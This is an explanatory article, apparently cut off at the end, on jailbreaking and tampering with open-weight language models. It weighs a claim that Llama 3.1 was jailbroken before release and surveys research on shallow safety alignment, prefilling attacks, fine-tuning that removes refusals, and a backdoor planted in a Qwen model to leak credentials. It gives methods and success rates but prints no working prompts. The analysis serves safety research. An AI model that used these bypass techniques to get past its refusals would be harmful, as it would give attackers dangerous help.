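# Jailbreaking Open-Weight AI Models Before and After Release, and Whether Open Release Makes Them More Secure

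## What open release changes, and what "secure" can mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, all of which are language models, programs that take in text and reply with text. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests. Developers of closed models such as Anthropic's Claude do the same but keep the models on their own servers, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its refusals in private. People disagree about how easy that is, whether a developer can find out how easy it is before release, and whether wide access helps defenders enough to offset the risk. One claim in the dispute is that somebody jailbroke Llama 3.1 before Meta released it in July 2024.

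### Weights, base models and safety fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights are the learned numbers that determine those probabilities, and they fit in an ordinary file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the larger model at about 117 billion parameters and 60.8 gibibytes, which a single 80-gigabyte data-centre chip can hold. The smaller model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory.

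Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed the model text (trillions of tokens for gpt-oss) and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Pretraining uses most of the compute, and the whole training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours. The result is a base model, which mostly just continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, since many web pages contain lists of questions.

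Post-training turns the base model into an instruction-tuned one, which treats its input as a request and replies to it. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) describes several rounds of post-training for Llama 3.1. Each round included training to imitate example answers, training on which of two answers is better, and a step of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse.

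Safety fine-tuning pushes the probability of refusing a harmful request close to 1. It does not have to remove anything the model learned in pretraining, and mostly it seems not to. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured willingness and knowledge separately in Llama 3 models of five sizes. It measured willingness by asking open-ended questions about biological weapons and counting how often the model complied. It measured knowledge with a multiple-choice biology test, using the probability the model gave to each answer letter so that refusals could not hide what the model knew. The models as Meta released them typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, though the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 complied much more often. With the safeguards removed, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Test accuracy hardly changed, ranging from about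 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest with or without safeguards.

A multiple-choice test is only a proxy for useful knowledge, and the same team found a loss that the test missed. Models retrained to comply gave noticeably worse answers to harmless trivia questions, so it is a little too strong to say that the knowledge is untouched. But the general picture fits other work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, repeats a description of safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain in place. Filtering the pretraining data is different, because it is hard to get a model to produce knowledge it never learned.

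### What a host can do

Hosted access means using a model that runs on someone else's servers, through a chat window or a programming interface (an API). The host sits between the user and the weights, and most of what people think of as a chatbot's security depends on that position. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) describe the controls a developer loses on release. The table lists them alongside the one safeguard that remains after download.

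| Safeguard | While the model is hosted | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering requests and answers | The host checks every exchange | The user can switch off any filter that came with the model |
| Logging and monitoring | The host can search its traffic for abuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Identity checks and bans | The host can turn users away | Nobody needs an account |
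| Patching | One update reaches every user | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies keep working |
| Withdrawal | The host can switch the model off | The developer can take down the download page, but copies remain |
| Refusals trained into the weights | Users cannot reach the weights | The refusals last until someone changes the weights |

Casper and colleagues illustrate withdrawal with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI withdrew it and restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. On the day of release, OpenAI warned in the model card that determined attackers could retrain the model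 and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access.

The right-hand column makes the situation look a little starker than it is in practice. Taking down a download page still slows a model's spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The institute adds that filters supplied with the weights are trivial to disable but help against accidents and unsophisticated users. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model also has a host's controls over its own customers, but anyone it bans can download the weights.

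### Open-weight and open-source

Most open-weight models are not open source, though companies and newspapers often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code, the form in which a programmer would normally change the program, under a licence that lets people use and modify it. The nearest equivalent for AI is contested, but the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* requires the weights, the code that produced them and information about the training data. gpt-oss has a permissive licence but doesn't meet this definition, because OpenAI kept the training data. Llama doesn't meet it either, because Meta withholds the training code and attaches restrictive licence conditions, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Meta still used "open source" in the title of its Llama 3.1 announcement.

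This distinction favors attackers. An attacker needs only the weights to strip out a model's refusals, while a defender who wants to find a hidden flaw and trace its origin would also like to see the training data and code, which are usually unavailable. Security arguments from open-source software may therefore not fully apply to open-weight models.

### Jailbreaks and tampering

Jailbreaking and tampering are the two ways to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply without changing its weights. Tampering alters either the weights or the internal signals they produce while the model runs. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and argues that tests using only inputs cannot measure the realistic risk from an open-weight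 model.

Jailbreaks work on both hosted and downloaded models, though the host of a closed model may notice them and respond. Tampering mostly requires the weights, except when a host lets customers fine-tune a model through its API. Researchers have removed safeguards that way too. Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten training examples were enough to undo the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The host can still inspect the training data and close the service.

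A jailbreak also has to work on every request, whereas someone who tampers with a model does the work once and can then share a copy that answers anyone's requests without a jailbreak. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the Chinese model developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also wear down a model's refusals without anyone intending it.

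Some attacks use a model's weights but still count as jailbreaks because they leave the weights unchanged. For example, an attacker can use an open model's weights to compute a string of characters that defeats its refusals, then type that string into the prompt. The same string may also work on similar closed models, so open weights can help attackers jailbreak those too.

### Attack success rate

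Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under that attack. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests without a jailbreak and the model answers 3, then sends the same 100 with a jailbreak and the model answers 12. The attack success rate is 12%, against a baseline of 3%.

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how many tries the tester allows. If a request has a chance *p* of getting an answer on each independent try, the chance of at least one answer in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 1%, that chance is 1% for one try, about 40% for 50 tries and 98% for 392. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 in which one attack had 392 tries per request and the other had one. The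 reported success rates were 89% and 31% respectively, which do not support the published conclusion that the first attack was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues also had a smaller Llama 2 model answer each of 160 *unaltered* requests from another study 50 times. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests.

For open weights, the figure for many tries is probably the relevant one, because a person running the model at home can keep trying, limited only by the cost of electricity. A host can limit how fast a customer sends requests, and might well notice the same request arriving 392 times.

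Grading errors also distort the attack success rate. Testers commonly use a second model to judge whether an answer was harmful. If the tested model gives 10 harmful answers to 100 requests, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, the judge will report about 9 + 9 = 18 successes, nearly double the true number. The requests may be poor, too. One of the "harmful" prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues found in a large study asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. An attack success rate reported without the number of tries, the judge and the test set is little help in deciding whether one model is safer than another.

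### Three meanings of "secure"

People who call an open-weight model secure, or insecure, may have quite different things in mind.

One meaning of "secure" is *misuse resistance*, the model's ability to withstand a user who wants to cause harm. Because the user holds the weights, the model must resist both jailbreaks and tampering. Headlines about jailbroken models concern this kind of security, which attack success rates measure imperfectly.

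Another sense is *safe deployment*, meaning that an organisation that wants safety can build a safe product from the model. The deployer and the developer both want the model to be safe, and the threats are the deployer's customers, its own mistakes and anyone who handled the file before it arrived. Meta had this sense in mind when it promoted "system-level" safety for Llama 3.1 and offered developers separate filter models such as Llama Guard 3. The deployer has to do the work. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to add their own input filters, output moderation, access restrictions and human oversight, because safeguards run by the original provider are "no longer universally enforceable". They also advise checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one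 the developer published. The security company ProjectDiscovery showed why this check is sensible when it used a public dataset and one rented chip to hide a backdoor in a Qwen model. The altered model disclosed a project's credentials when the trigger appeared.

The last is *societal defence*, the claim that the world is better protected because the model is widely available. This claim concerns the combined effect of everyone's use of the model. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) opens with the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Tse and colleagues describe a more specific mechanism, in which defenders run open-weight models on their own machines to find vulnerabilities and respond to incidents, without depending on a few closed providers. Attackers can use the same models to look for vulnerabilities, so the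 claim depends on which side gains more, and no test of a single model can settle that.

A model can do well on safe deployment but badly on misuse resistance. For example, a hospital might run gpt-oss-120b on its own servers to summarise patient notes. It would verify the model file, filter inputs and outputs, keep logs, and give staff a chat window with no access to the weights. Staff would use it as they would a hosted model, and the hospital would have every control in the middle column of the table. Patient data would never leave the building, which a closed model on another company's servers could not offer.

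Someone who wants to cause harm can download the same file without any of the hospital's controls. Only the model's refusal training remains, and further training can remove it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. OpenAI still released the model. It justified the release with a separate finding that even a version trained for biological and cyber harm stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability.

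## The claim that Llama 3.1 was jailbroken before its public release

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, and the best account of its first public jailbreak dates it to the same day. No source establishes an earlier one. Copies of the largest model seem to have leaked about a day before the announcement, so the claim may come from confusing the leak with the jailbreak. The claim can also be read in a few other ways, one of which is probably true but less dramatic.

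### The leak

Llama 3.1 comes in three sizes, with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and Meta made a base and an instruction-tuned version of each. The leak involved the largest size, usually called 405B. The fullest record is *Llama 3.1* (2024), an issue of the AI News newsletter that summarised two days of discussion on Reddit, Discord and X. It lists a Reddit post offering the 405B *base* model through a Hugging Face link, a magnet link and a torrent (the last two let users copy a file from one another's computers). The post credited a thread on the anonymous message board 4chan.

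The leaked file was 764 gibibytes (about 820 gigabytes), which roughly matches the size of 405 billion parameters at two bytes each. The size doesn't show whether it was the base or instruction-tuned version, because both are equally large. The evidence that it was the base model is the label on the Reddit post.

Only a rough timeline is possible:

- **About 20 July.** In a Reddit thread from the day before the expected announcement, someone reported that a Hugging Face repository containing the model had been visible two days earlier. Nothing else confirms this.
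- **22 July, 17:51 UTC.** NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, a republished blog post, cites a post on X in its account of the leak. Identification numbers on X encode the time of posting, and this one decodes to 17:51 UTC, which was late morning in California.
- **23 July, 01:25, time zone unknown.** This is the time on Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024). The magnet link was already circulating, and the Hugging Face repository had already gone. Wallstreetcn is a Chinese financial news site, so the time could be Beijing time or UTC. It was still 22 July at Meta's headquarters in California either way.
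- **23 July, before the announcement.** GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, a newsletter written on release day, put the alleged leak at "yesterday".

Nobody has established how the weights leaked. NewBeeNLP thought the repository's owner had failed to make it private in time, while some Reddit users suspected Meta of leaking the model for publicity. Wallstreetcn mentioned Microsoft's Azure pages on GitHub as the source, but this was probably a separate leak of benchmark scores, which Reddit users were discussing at the same time.

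It is also uncertain whether the file was genuine. AI News used a language model to write its recaps, and they contradict each other. One entry calls the leak "likely false", while another describes the model as available for download. Wallstreetcn and NewBeeNLP share so much of their wording that they hardly count as independent sources. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, could have shown whether the leaked file matched the one Meta published, but none of these accounts reports such a comparison. A real leak still seems more likely than not, given the size of the file and the repeated mentions of a deleted repository.

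### Release day

In an announcement that Notebookcheck reproduced, Meta made the model available to download "starting today" from its site and Hugging Face. People without the hardware to run it could use a cloud service instead. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* reported that 25 companies would host the model, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The jailbreak came from Pliny the Prompter, a pseudonymous X user already well known for jailbreaking new models soon after launch. VentureBeat (2024) interviewed Pliny after one such case. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a closed model, at around 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a working jailbreak at 2:29 p.m. that day.

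The main source for the claim about Llama 3.1 is *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Zvi Mowshowitz's long review of the model, written just after its release. Mowshowitz mentions the jailbreak in an aside about how little Meta's safeguards would matter to anyone determined to get around them. He writes that an easy alternative to removing the safeguards was to "jailbreak on day one", which Pliny had done "once again", calling it "a piece of cake".

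That passage gives only the day of the jailbreak. It doesn't specify whether Pliny used a hosted copy or a downloaded one, or how many harmful requests the model answered. If Pliny posted on the morning of 23 July, shortly before Meta's announcement, then "day one" and "before release" could both be true in a very narrow sense, but a lead of an hour or so would have given Meta no useful warning. The ID of Pliny's post would settle the timing, just as the ID in NewBeeNLP's references dates the earlier post.

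It is unknown who first said that Llama 3.1 was jailbroken "before release". The claim doesn't appear in any of the accounts from that week, including one by a critic with good reason to repeat it. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024), published three days after the release, argued that the model's safeguards were flimsy. As evidence, it cited Llama 2, whose safeguards researchers had already removed cheaply. The omission is weak evidence against the claim, since the organisation may not have followed jailbreakers on X. Still, a pre-release jailbreak of Llama 3.1 would have been a better example.

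### Four ways to read the claim

If the claim means that someone jailbroke the *leaked* weights, the problem is that the leaked model was apparently the base model, which had no safety fine-tuning. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, a repackaged version of the same base model, carries a notice that it "hasn't been fine tuned to follow your instructions". Anyone who got harmful text from the leaked model therefore had not broken any refusal training. Some of the Reddit users in AI News' summary wanted the leaked file because they preferred a model without guardrails and did not want to wait for the official release.

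Perhaps the label was wrong, and the instruction-tuned version leaked. Someone could then have jailbroken the model on 22 July, before its release, though doing so would have been awkward and there is no report that anyone did. Wallstreetcn reported download speeds of around 14 megabytes per second, at which the file takes about 16 hours to download. Even after compression to half a byte per parameter, the model needs about 200 gigabytes of memory. One Reddit user was planning to try running it on seven graphics cards with 168 gigabytes between them. Others suggested renting a server with a very large amount of ordinary memory for $200 to $250 a month, which might produce one or two tokens per second. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes between four and eight minutes.

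*Early hosted access* is a more practical route. Twenty-five companies couldn't have offered the model on release day unless at least some of them had it beforehand, and the benchmark scores on Microsoft's pages suggest that its preparations were well advanced. An employee or invited tester could have tried to jailbreak one of these copies. Success would fully count as a jailbreak before release, because the partners were presumably preparing the instruction-tuned model that customers would use. But again, no source describes such a jailbreak, and the only support for the idea is that the opportunity existed.

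The claim might also have started with an earlier model. The Decoder's *A simple trick makes Meta's Llama 3 model go rogue* reported that Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had jailbroken Llama 3, the previous version. That happened after the public release of Llama 3 and before that of Llama 3.1. The two models were easy to confuse because GenAI360 and Mowshowitz both called the new one "Llama-3 405B", or something very close to it, in their headlines. Someone who later read that "Llama 3" had been jailbroken before July 2024 could easily have thought this meant Llama 3.1.

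An older leak could have added to the confusion. In February 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, and a week later it was on 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. A software engineer then turned one of the smaller versions into a chatbot, and users got it to produce hate speech. The engineer had downloaded the model legitimately, but a reader could misremember this as people removing the limits from a leaked Llama before its public release.

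The claim is probably true if it means that Meta's own testers jailbroke Llama 3.1. Meta held repeated red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. It says the goal was to find risks through adversarial prompting, and it used the results to improve its fine-tuning data. Meta doesn't report how many attacks succeeded, but it would be strange if none had, since the exercises would then have given it little to learn from. Developers are supposed to jailbreak their own models in this way before release, and they do so with almost every major model.

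### Nobody needed a jailbreak

The argument over timing matters less for Llama 3.1 than it might for another model, because Meta published the 405B base model as well as the instruction-tuned one. Anyone who wanted a version without refusals could download it from Meta's official Hugging Face page. Mowshowitz thought publishing the base model was reasonable, because Meta was releasing the weights and its safety measures would not hold anyway.

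A base model is less convenient than a chatbot because the user has to write the beginning of the kind of document they want, or give a few sample questions and answers for the model to continue. Early users still found this one unusually easy to work with. Mowshowitz quotes one who was struck that it produced coherent text by default, even from short prompts, which base models usually handle poorly.

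People who wanted a chatbot without refusals could also fine-tune the model. On release day, AI News reported that a Discord user planned to fine-tune the 405B model into an "uncensored" version and share it on Hugging Face, and expected the training to take several weeks. Pliny's jailbreak was quicker and needed no training hardware. It was also more convenient than the official base model, but it didn't give anyone access to knowledge that Meta had otherwise withheld.

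### Jailbreaks of later models

Pliny has continued to publish jailbreaks soon after new models appear. In August 2025, Pliny jailbroke OpenAI's gpt-oss within hours of its release, when the weights were already public. Pliny jailbroke Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, through hosted access on 17 July 2026, when people expected the weights about ten days later. The table compares these cases with the two from 2024.

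| Model | When Pliny jailbroke it | State of the weights | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About four hours after launch, May 2024 | Closed | Patch the hosted model for every user |
| Llama 3.1 | Release day, July 2024 | Public that day | Publish a better version and hope people switch |
| gpt-oss | Within hours of release, August 2025 | Public | Publish a better version and hope people switch |
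| Kimi K3 | 17 July 2026 | Expected about ten days later | Change the model before publishing it |

The description "jailbroken before its open release" fits Kimi K3 much better than Llama 3.1. But "release" here means only the release of the weights, because the public could already use Kimi K3 as a service when it was jailbroken.

A successful jailbreak of a hosted model is stronger evidence about the weights than a failed one, because an attacker must get past both the model's own refusals and any filters the host has added. An attack that succeeds will probably work at least as well on a downloaded copy of the same model, which doesn't have the host's filters. If an attack fails, the filters may have stopped it, and the weights alone could still be easy to jailbreak. Pliny told VentureBeat that the hardest systems to jailbreak included those with strict content filters that wipe the whole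 conversation.

### What a jailbreak before release would show

If a developer fixes a flaw before publishing a model, everyone who downloads the model gets the fix, whereas later fixes don't reach copies people already have. In its model card for Llama 3.1, which Mozilla reproduces, Meta promises safety improvements in future versions of the tuned models. This is a sensible policy, but someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to upgrade.

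If a jailbreak becomes known before the weights are published, the developer has a last chance to fix every copy at once. The simplest way to find out whether the developer changed anything is to run the same jailbreak many times on both the hosted preview and the published weights. If it works equally often on both, the developer either changed nothing or made a change that didn't help. For Kimi K3, this comparison would be more informative than the original jailbreak.

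The amount of warning matters too. Suppose somebody had jailbroken Llama 3.1 on 22 July and told Meta immediately. One day is very little time to retrain a model of that size, check that the fix hasn't made it refuse harmless requests, and send new files to 25 hosting partners. Meta could have postponed the launch, but probably couldn't have done much else. Ten days would have given it a better chance of completing at least another round of safety fine-tuning.

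A leak shortens the time a developer has to fix a model, because a fix must be made before the first copy gets out, which may be days before the official release date. Once strangers were sharing the 405B file by magnet link, neither deleting the repository nor changing the model could affect their copies. The leak did Meta little harm, since the company was about to publish the same base model anyway. A leak would be much more serious for a developer that planned to keep its base model private or to make late changes to the tuned one.

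Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* argues that patches to closed models at least force attackers to keep inventing new techniques. But Pliny claimed in the VentureBeat interview that no one had ever fully patched any of the jailbreaks, and that a few retries or "a couple of word changes" would get an old prompt working again. Pliny has a reputation to protect, and the interview includes no test of the claim. If it is even roughly right, though, training a model to refuse one particular prompt just before release would do little good. The developer would need to make the model resist a whole family of similar prompts, and could find out whether that had worked only by testing variations left out of the training.

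Even a thorough fix would mainly help people who want the model to refuse harmful requests, such as a company using the tuned version as a customer-service assistant. Someone with the weights can avoid the improved refusals by using the base model, if one is available, or by retraining the tuned model.

None of this shows whether a model is dangerous. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the research organisation FAR.AI's summary of the work by Dombrowski and colleagues on Llama models, combines their separate measures of biological knowledge (test accuracy) and willingness (compliance) into one estimate:

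effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy × compliance

A jailbreak raises only a model's compliance. Suppose two models score 30% and 80% on the knowledge test, and the same jailbreak raises compliance from 5% to 90% in both. The first model's combined score rises from 0.015 to 0.27 and the second's from 0.04 to 0.72, but the jailbreak would look equally impressive in a screenshot of either one. Most of the first model's 0.27 doesn't reflect knowledge, because random guessing on a test with four possible answers gives 25% accuracy, which at 90% compliance already comes to about 0.23.

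Jailbreakers' demonstrations are often poor evidence of the worst a model can do. As examples of what Pliny's prompt unlocked in GPT-4o, VentureBeat gave explicit song lyrics and attempts to diagnose medical conditions from X-ray images. OpenAI had reasons to block both, but neither shows much about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

When he wrote about Llama 3.1, Mowshowitz took it for granted that anyone who wanted to get around Meta's safeguards would succeed, but he was still more than 99% confident that the model was safe enough to release. He based this confidence on experience with other models of about the same ability. He gave little weight to Meta's own tests, which had found no meaningful increase in what attackers could do, because he doubted the tests would have caught a danger if there had been one.

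## Attacks that leave the weights unchanged

A model writes a refusal one token at a time, like any other text, so the first few words of an answer strongly influence the rest. Someone who can change those words, through the prompt or by writing them directly, can often get a harmful answer without changing the model's weights.

### Safety that is a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety fine-tuning tends to change the model's probabilities mainly for the first few tokens of an answer and leave the later ones close to the base model's. They call this *shallow safety alignment*.

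Their evidence comes from small versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, tested on 330 harmful requests. The tuned Llama 2 began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers also tested the base versions of both models, with and without a short refusal inserted at the start of each answer. Without the refusal, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma to 85.4%. With the most effective refusal, those figures fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Both models had apparently learned in pretraining that instructions rarely follow an apology, so a developer can make a model look safe by training it only to start with one.

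To see whether real safety fine-tuning works this way, Qi and colleagues fed the same harmful answers to each tuned model and its base model and compared their predictions at every token. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions move apart:

D = Σ *p*(token) × log[*p*(token) / *q*(token)]

Here *p* is the tuned model's probability, *q* is the base model's, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence was high for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much lower after that, so the tuned model predicted the rest of the answer much as the base model did.

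The usual training methods make this outcome likely. People who write example answers for a model to imitate don't write ones that start giving bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model gets rewards and penalties for answers it wrote itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it gets almost no training in what to do after one.

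### A toy example

Suppose a model can begin its answer to a harmful request in only two ways. It refuses with probability 0.99 and agrees with probability 0.01. After refusing it never gives harmful help, and after agreeing it does so 90% of the time. Then

P(harmful answer) = P(agrees) × P(harmful help, given that it agreed) = 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009

In an ordinary test, the model would give harmful help less than 1% of the time. If someone writes the agreeing words into the answer, that chance jumps to 90%. More safety fine-tuning of the same kind might cut the chance that the model starts by agreeing to 0.1%. The model would then look ten times safer in the ordinary test, but the chance of harmful help after an agreeing opening would still be 90%. Only training that makes the model less likely to give harmful help after such an opening can lower that figure.

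Other attacks raise the first factor less directly. Attackers can use a model's weights to compute a string that defeats its refusals, usually by searching for one that makes an agreeing opening more likely. This worked on 36.5% of the requests Qi and colleagues put to the tuned Llama 2. Another attack, which samples many answers under varied settings until one doesn't start with a refusal, worked on 54.9%.

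Qi and colleagues also tried to lower the second factor by training the tuned Llama 2 on 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The training reduced the success rate of writing the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer for the model from 42–57% to 3–5%. Success fell to 18.4% for computed strings and 11.3% for repeated sampling, and the model lost only a little general quality.

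The results against written openings may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the test openings were the beginnings of harmful answers, much like those in the training examples, and an attacker can choose a different kind. Still, later work has continued in the same direction. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages that suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did, and the resulting models resisted written openings better.

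### Who can write the start of an answer

*Prefilling* means writing the opening words of a model's answer so that the model continues from them. It is possible because the software around the model assembles the conversation into a single sequence of tokens, with markers to show where the user's message ends and the answer begins. To prefill an answer, the software adds words after the last marker and has the model generate the next token. The model's calculation contains no record of who wrote the earlier tokens.

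Anyone who runs a model on their own machine controls the software that runs it, so a developer can't stop people who have the weights from prefilling answers. A host can block prefilling by rejecting any request that includes a partly written answer. Some hosts allow it because it helps customers control the format of answers. Anthropic offered prefilling for Claude when Qi and colleagues wrote their paper.

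Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, tried prefilling on 11 models from four providers. The API blocked the attempt on three of them. The attack worked at least occasionally on the other eight, but even on the most vulnerable, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded only 15.7% of the time.

### Llama 3 in 2024

In April 2024, Haize Labs jailbroke Llama 3 with a prefilling attack. The Decoder reported that the company used a more compliant model to write the start of a harmful answer, then gave that text to Llama 3 to continue. Trendshift's *A Trivial Jailbreak Against Llama 3*, a copy of Haize Labs' own description, lists attack success rates of 72% for openings of at most 5 tokens, 92% for 25 tokens and 98% for 75 or more. Llama 3 could sometimes recover from a short opening and refuse, as the shallow-alignment account would predict for a model whose safety training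 had only a little depth.

Haize Labs suggested that language models may be unable to reflect on what they are saying while they say it, but that now looks too strong. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the model's internal signals at that point. The signals distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer the further the answer had gone. The model seems to register the harm even while it continues the text, and researchers can use that signal to bring back a refusal. But a person running the model at home could leave out the extra marker.

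### Fifty models in 2026

Newer models are still vulnerable. *Sockpuppetting*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found that three simple openings were enough to make the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 give harmful answers to 90% of requests. The figure was 99% for a Qwen3 model of the same size but 22% for an older Gemma model.

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), a much larger study from FAR.AI, tested 50 open-weight models with 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It tried 23 kinds of opening in five versions each, or 115 attempts per request. An attacker able to use all of them could get harmful help from nearly every model on close to 100% of requests. Among six large recent models, the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking,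 gave harmful help on 75% of requests. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family.

To control for the number of tries, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefilled opening. An updated DeepSeek-R1 still gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests, which left little room for prefilling to raise the rate. Most of the other large models refused far more consistently unless the researchers wrote an opening for them.

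Success depended heavily on the opening. On average across the six models, generic agreement worked on 19.6% of requests, agreement that mentioned the topic on 47.1%, and the most effective kind of opening on 73.7%. A developer who tests only generic agreement could easily overestimate a model's robustness.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and prefilling can affect that stage too. Several models put detailed harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The researchers reasonably counted these cases as successes, since anyone running the model can read its reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was harder to attack this way, with a success rate of 25%, but the rate rose to at least 99% when the researchers made the model skip the reasoning stage.

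### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 that Moonshot AI trained further. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI offered the model first through its own apps and API and promised to release the weights by 4 November 2026. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 5 November, Chinese time. Four days later, FAR.AI published a test by Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*.

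The model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers wrote the opening of its answer themselves, using the same short text every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. That figure is the highest rate they found, not an average, but the attack worked in every domain they tested. In terms of the toy example, Moonshot's safety training had made the first factor tiny and left the second close to 1.

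This attack is easier to spread than most of those in FAR.AI's earlier study, where another model wrote new openings for each request. Its text is fixed, so one person can produce it and everyone else can reuse it.

Running the model is the harder part. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, far more than a home computer can handle, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Most people will therefore use a hosted copy, where prefilling works only if the host permits it. A group with money can avoid this restriction by renting the hardware.

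### How useful the answers are

A model that complies with a harmful request may still give poor advice. In the 50-model study, Struppek and colleagues tried to allow for this by using two AI judges, neither of which received the prefilled opening. One scored how much an answer would help someone cause harm, from 0 to 5, and the other labelled it harmful or not. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 4 and the second judge labelled it harmful, which is a much stricter standard than the absence of a refusal.

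But nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The researchers expected most to be correct, because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. That is plausible for textbook facts but less so for laboratory procedures, where one wrong step can ruin the result. Most of the requests were also fairly general and needed little reasoning, so the study can't show how well a prefilled model would handle specialist problems.

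Prefilling can make a model less capable, depending on how the attacker does it. gpt-oss-120b normally solves 96.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test. When prefilling skipped the model's reasoning stage, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points with almost every kind of opening. With an opening tailored to the model, which kept the reasoning stage, the score fell by only 4.8 points, and the model still gave harmful help on 92.2% of requests. The Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing with most openings, but their prefilled answers to harmful requests were usually less thorough than those of abliterated copies, in which refusal is suppressed inside the model.

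The clearest outside evidence of Kimi's competence is in hacking. In results from American and British government testers, published by NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. K3.1 Pro is a stronger model in general, but Moonshot says it filtered hacking material out of the training data, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

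There is less evidence for biology. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that the security company Mindgard jailbroke two earlier Kimi models with prompts and got them to discuss biological weapons. Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work.

### The same attacks on hosted models

How well a host can respond depends on the attack.

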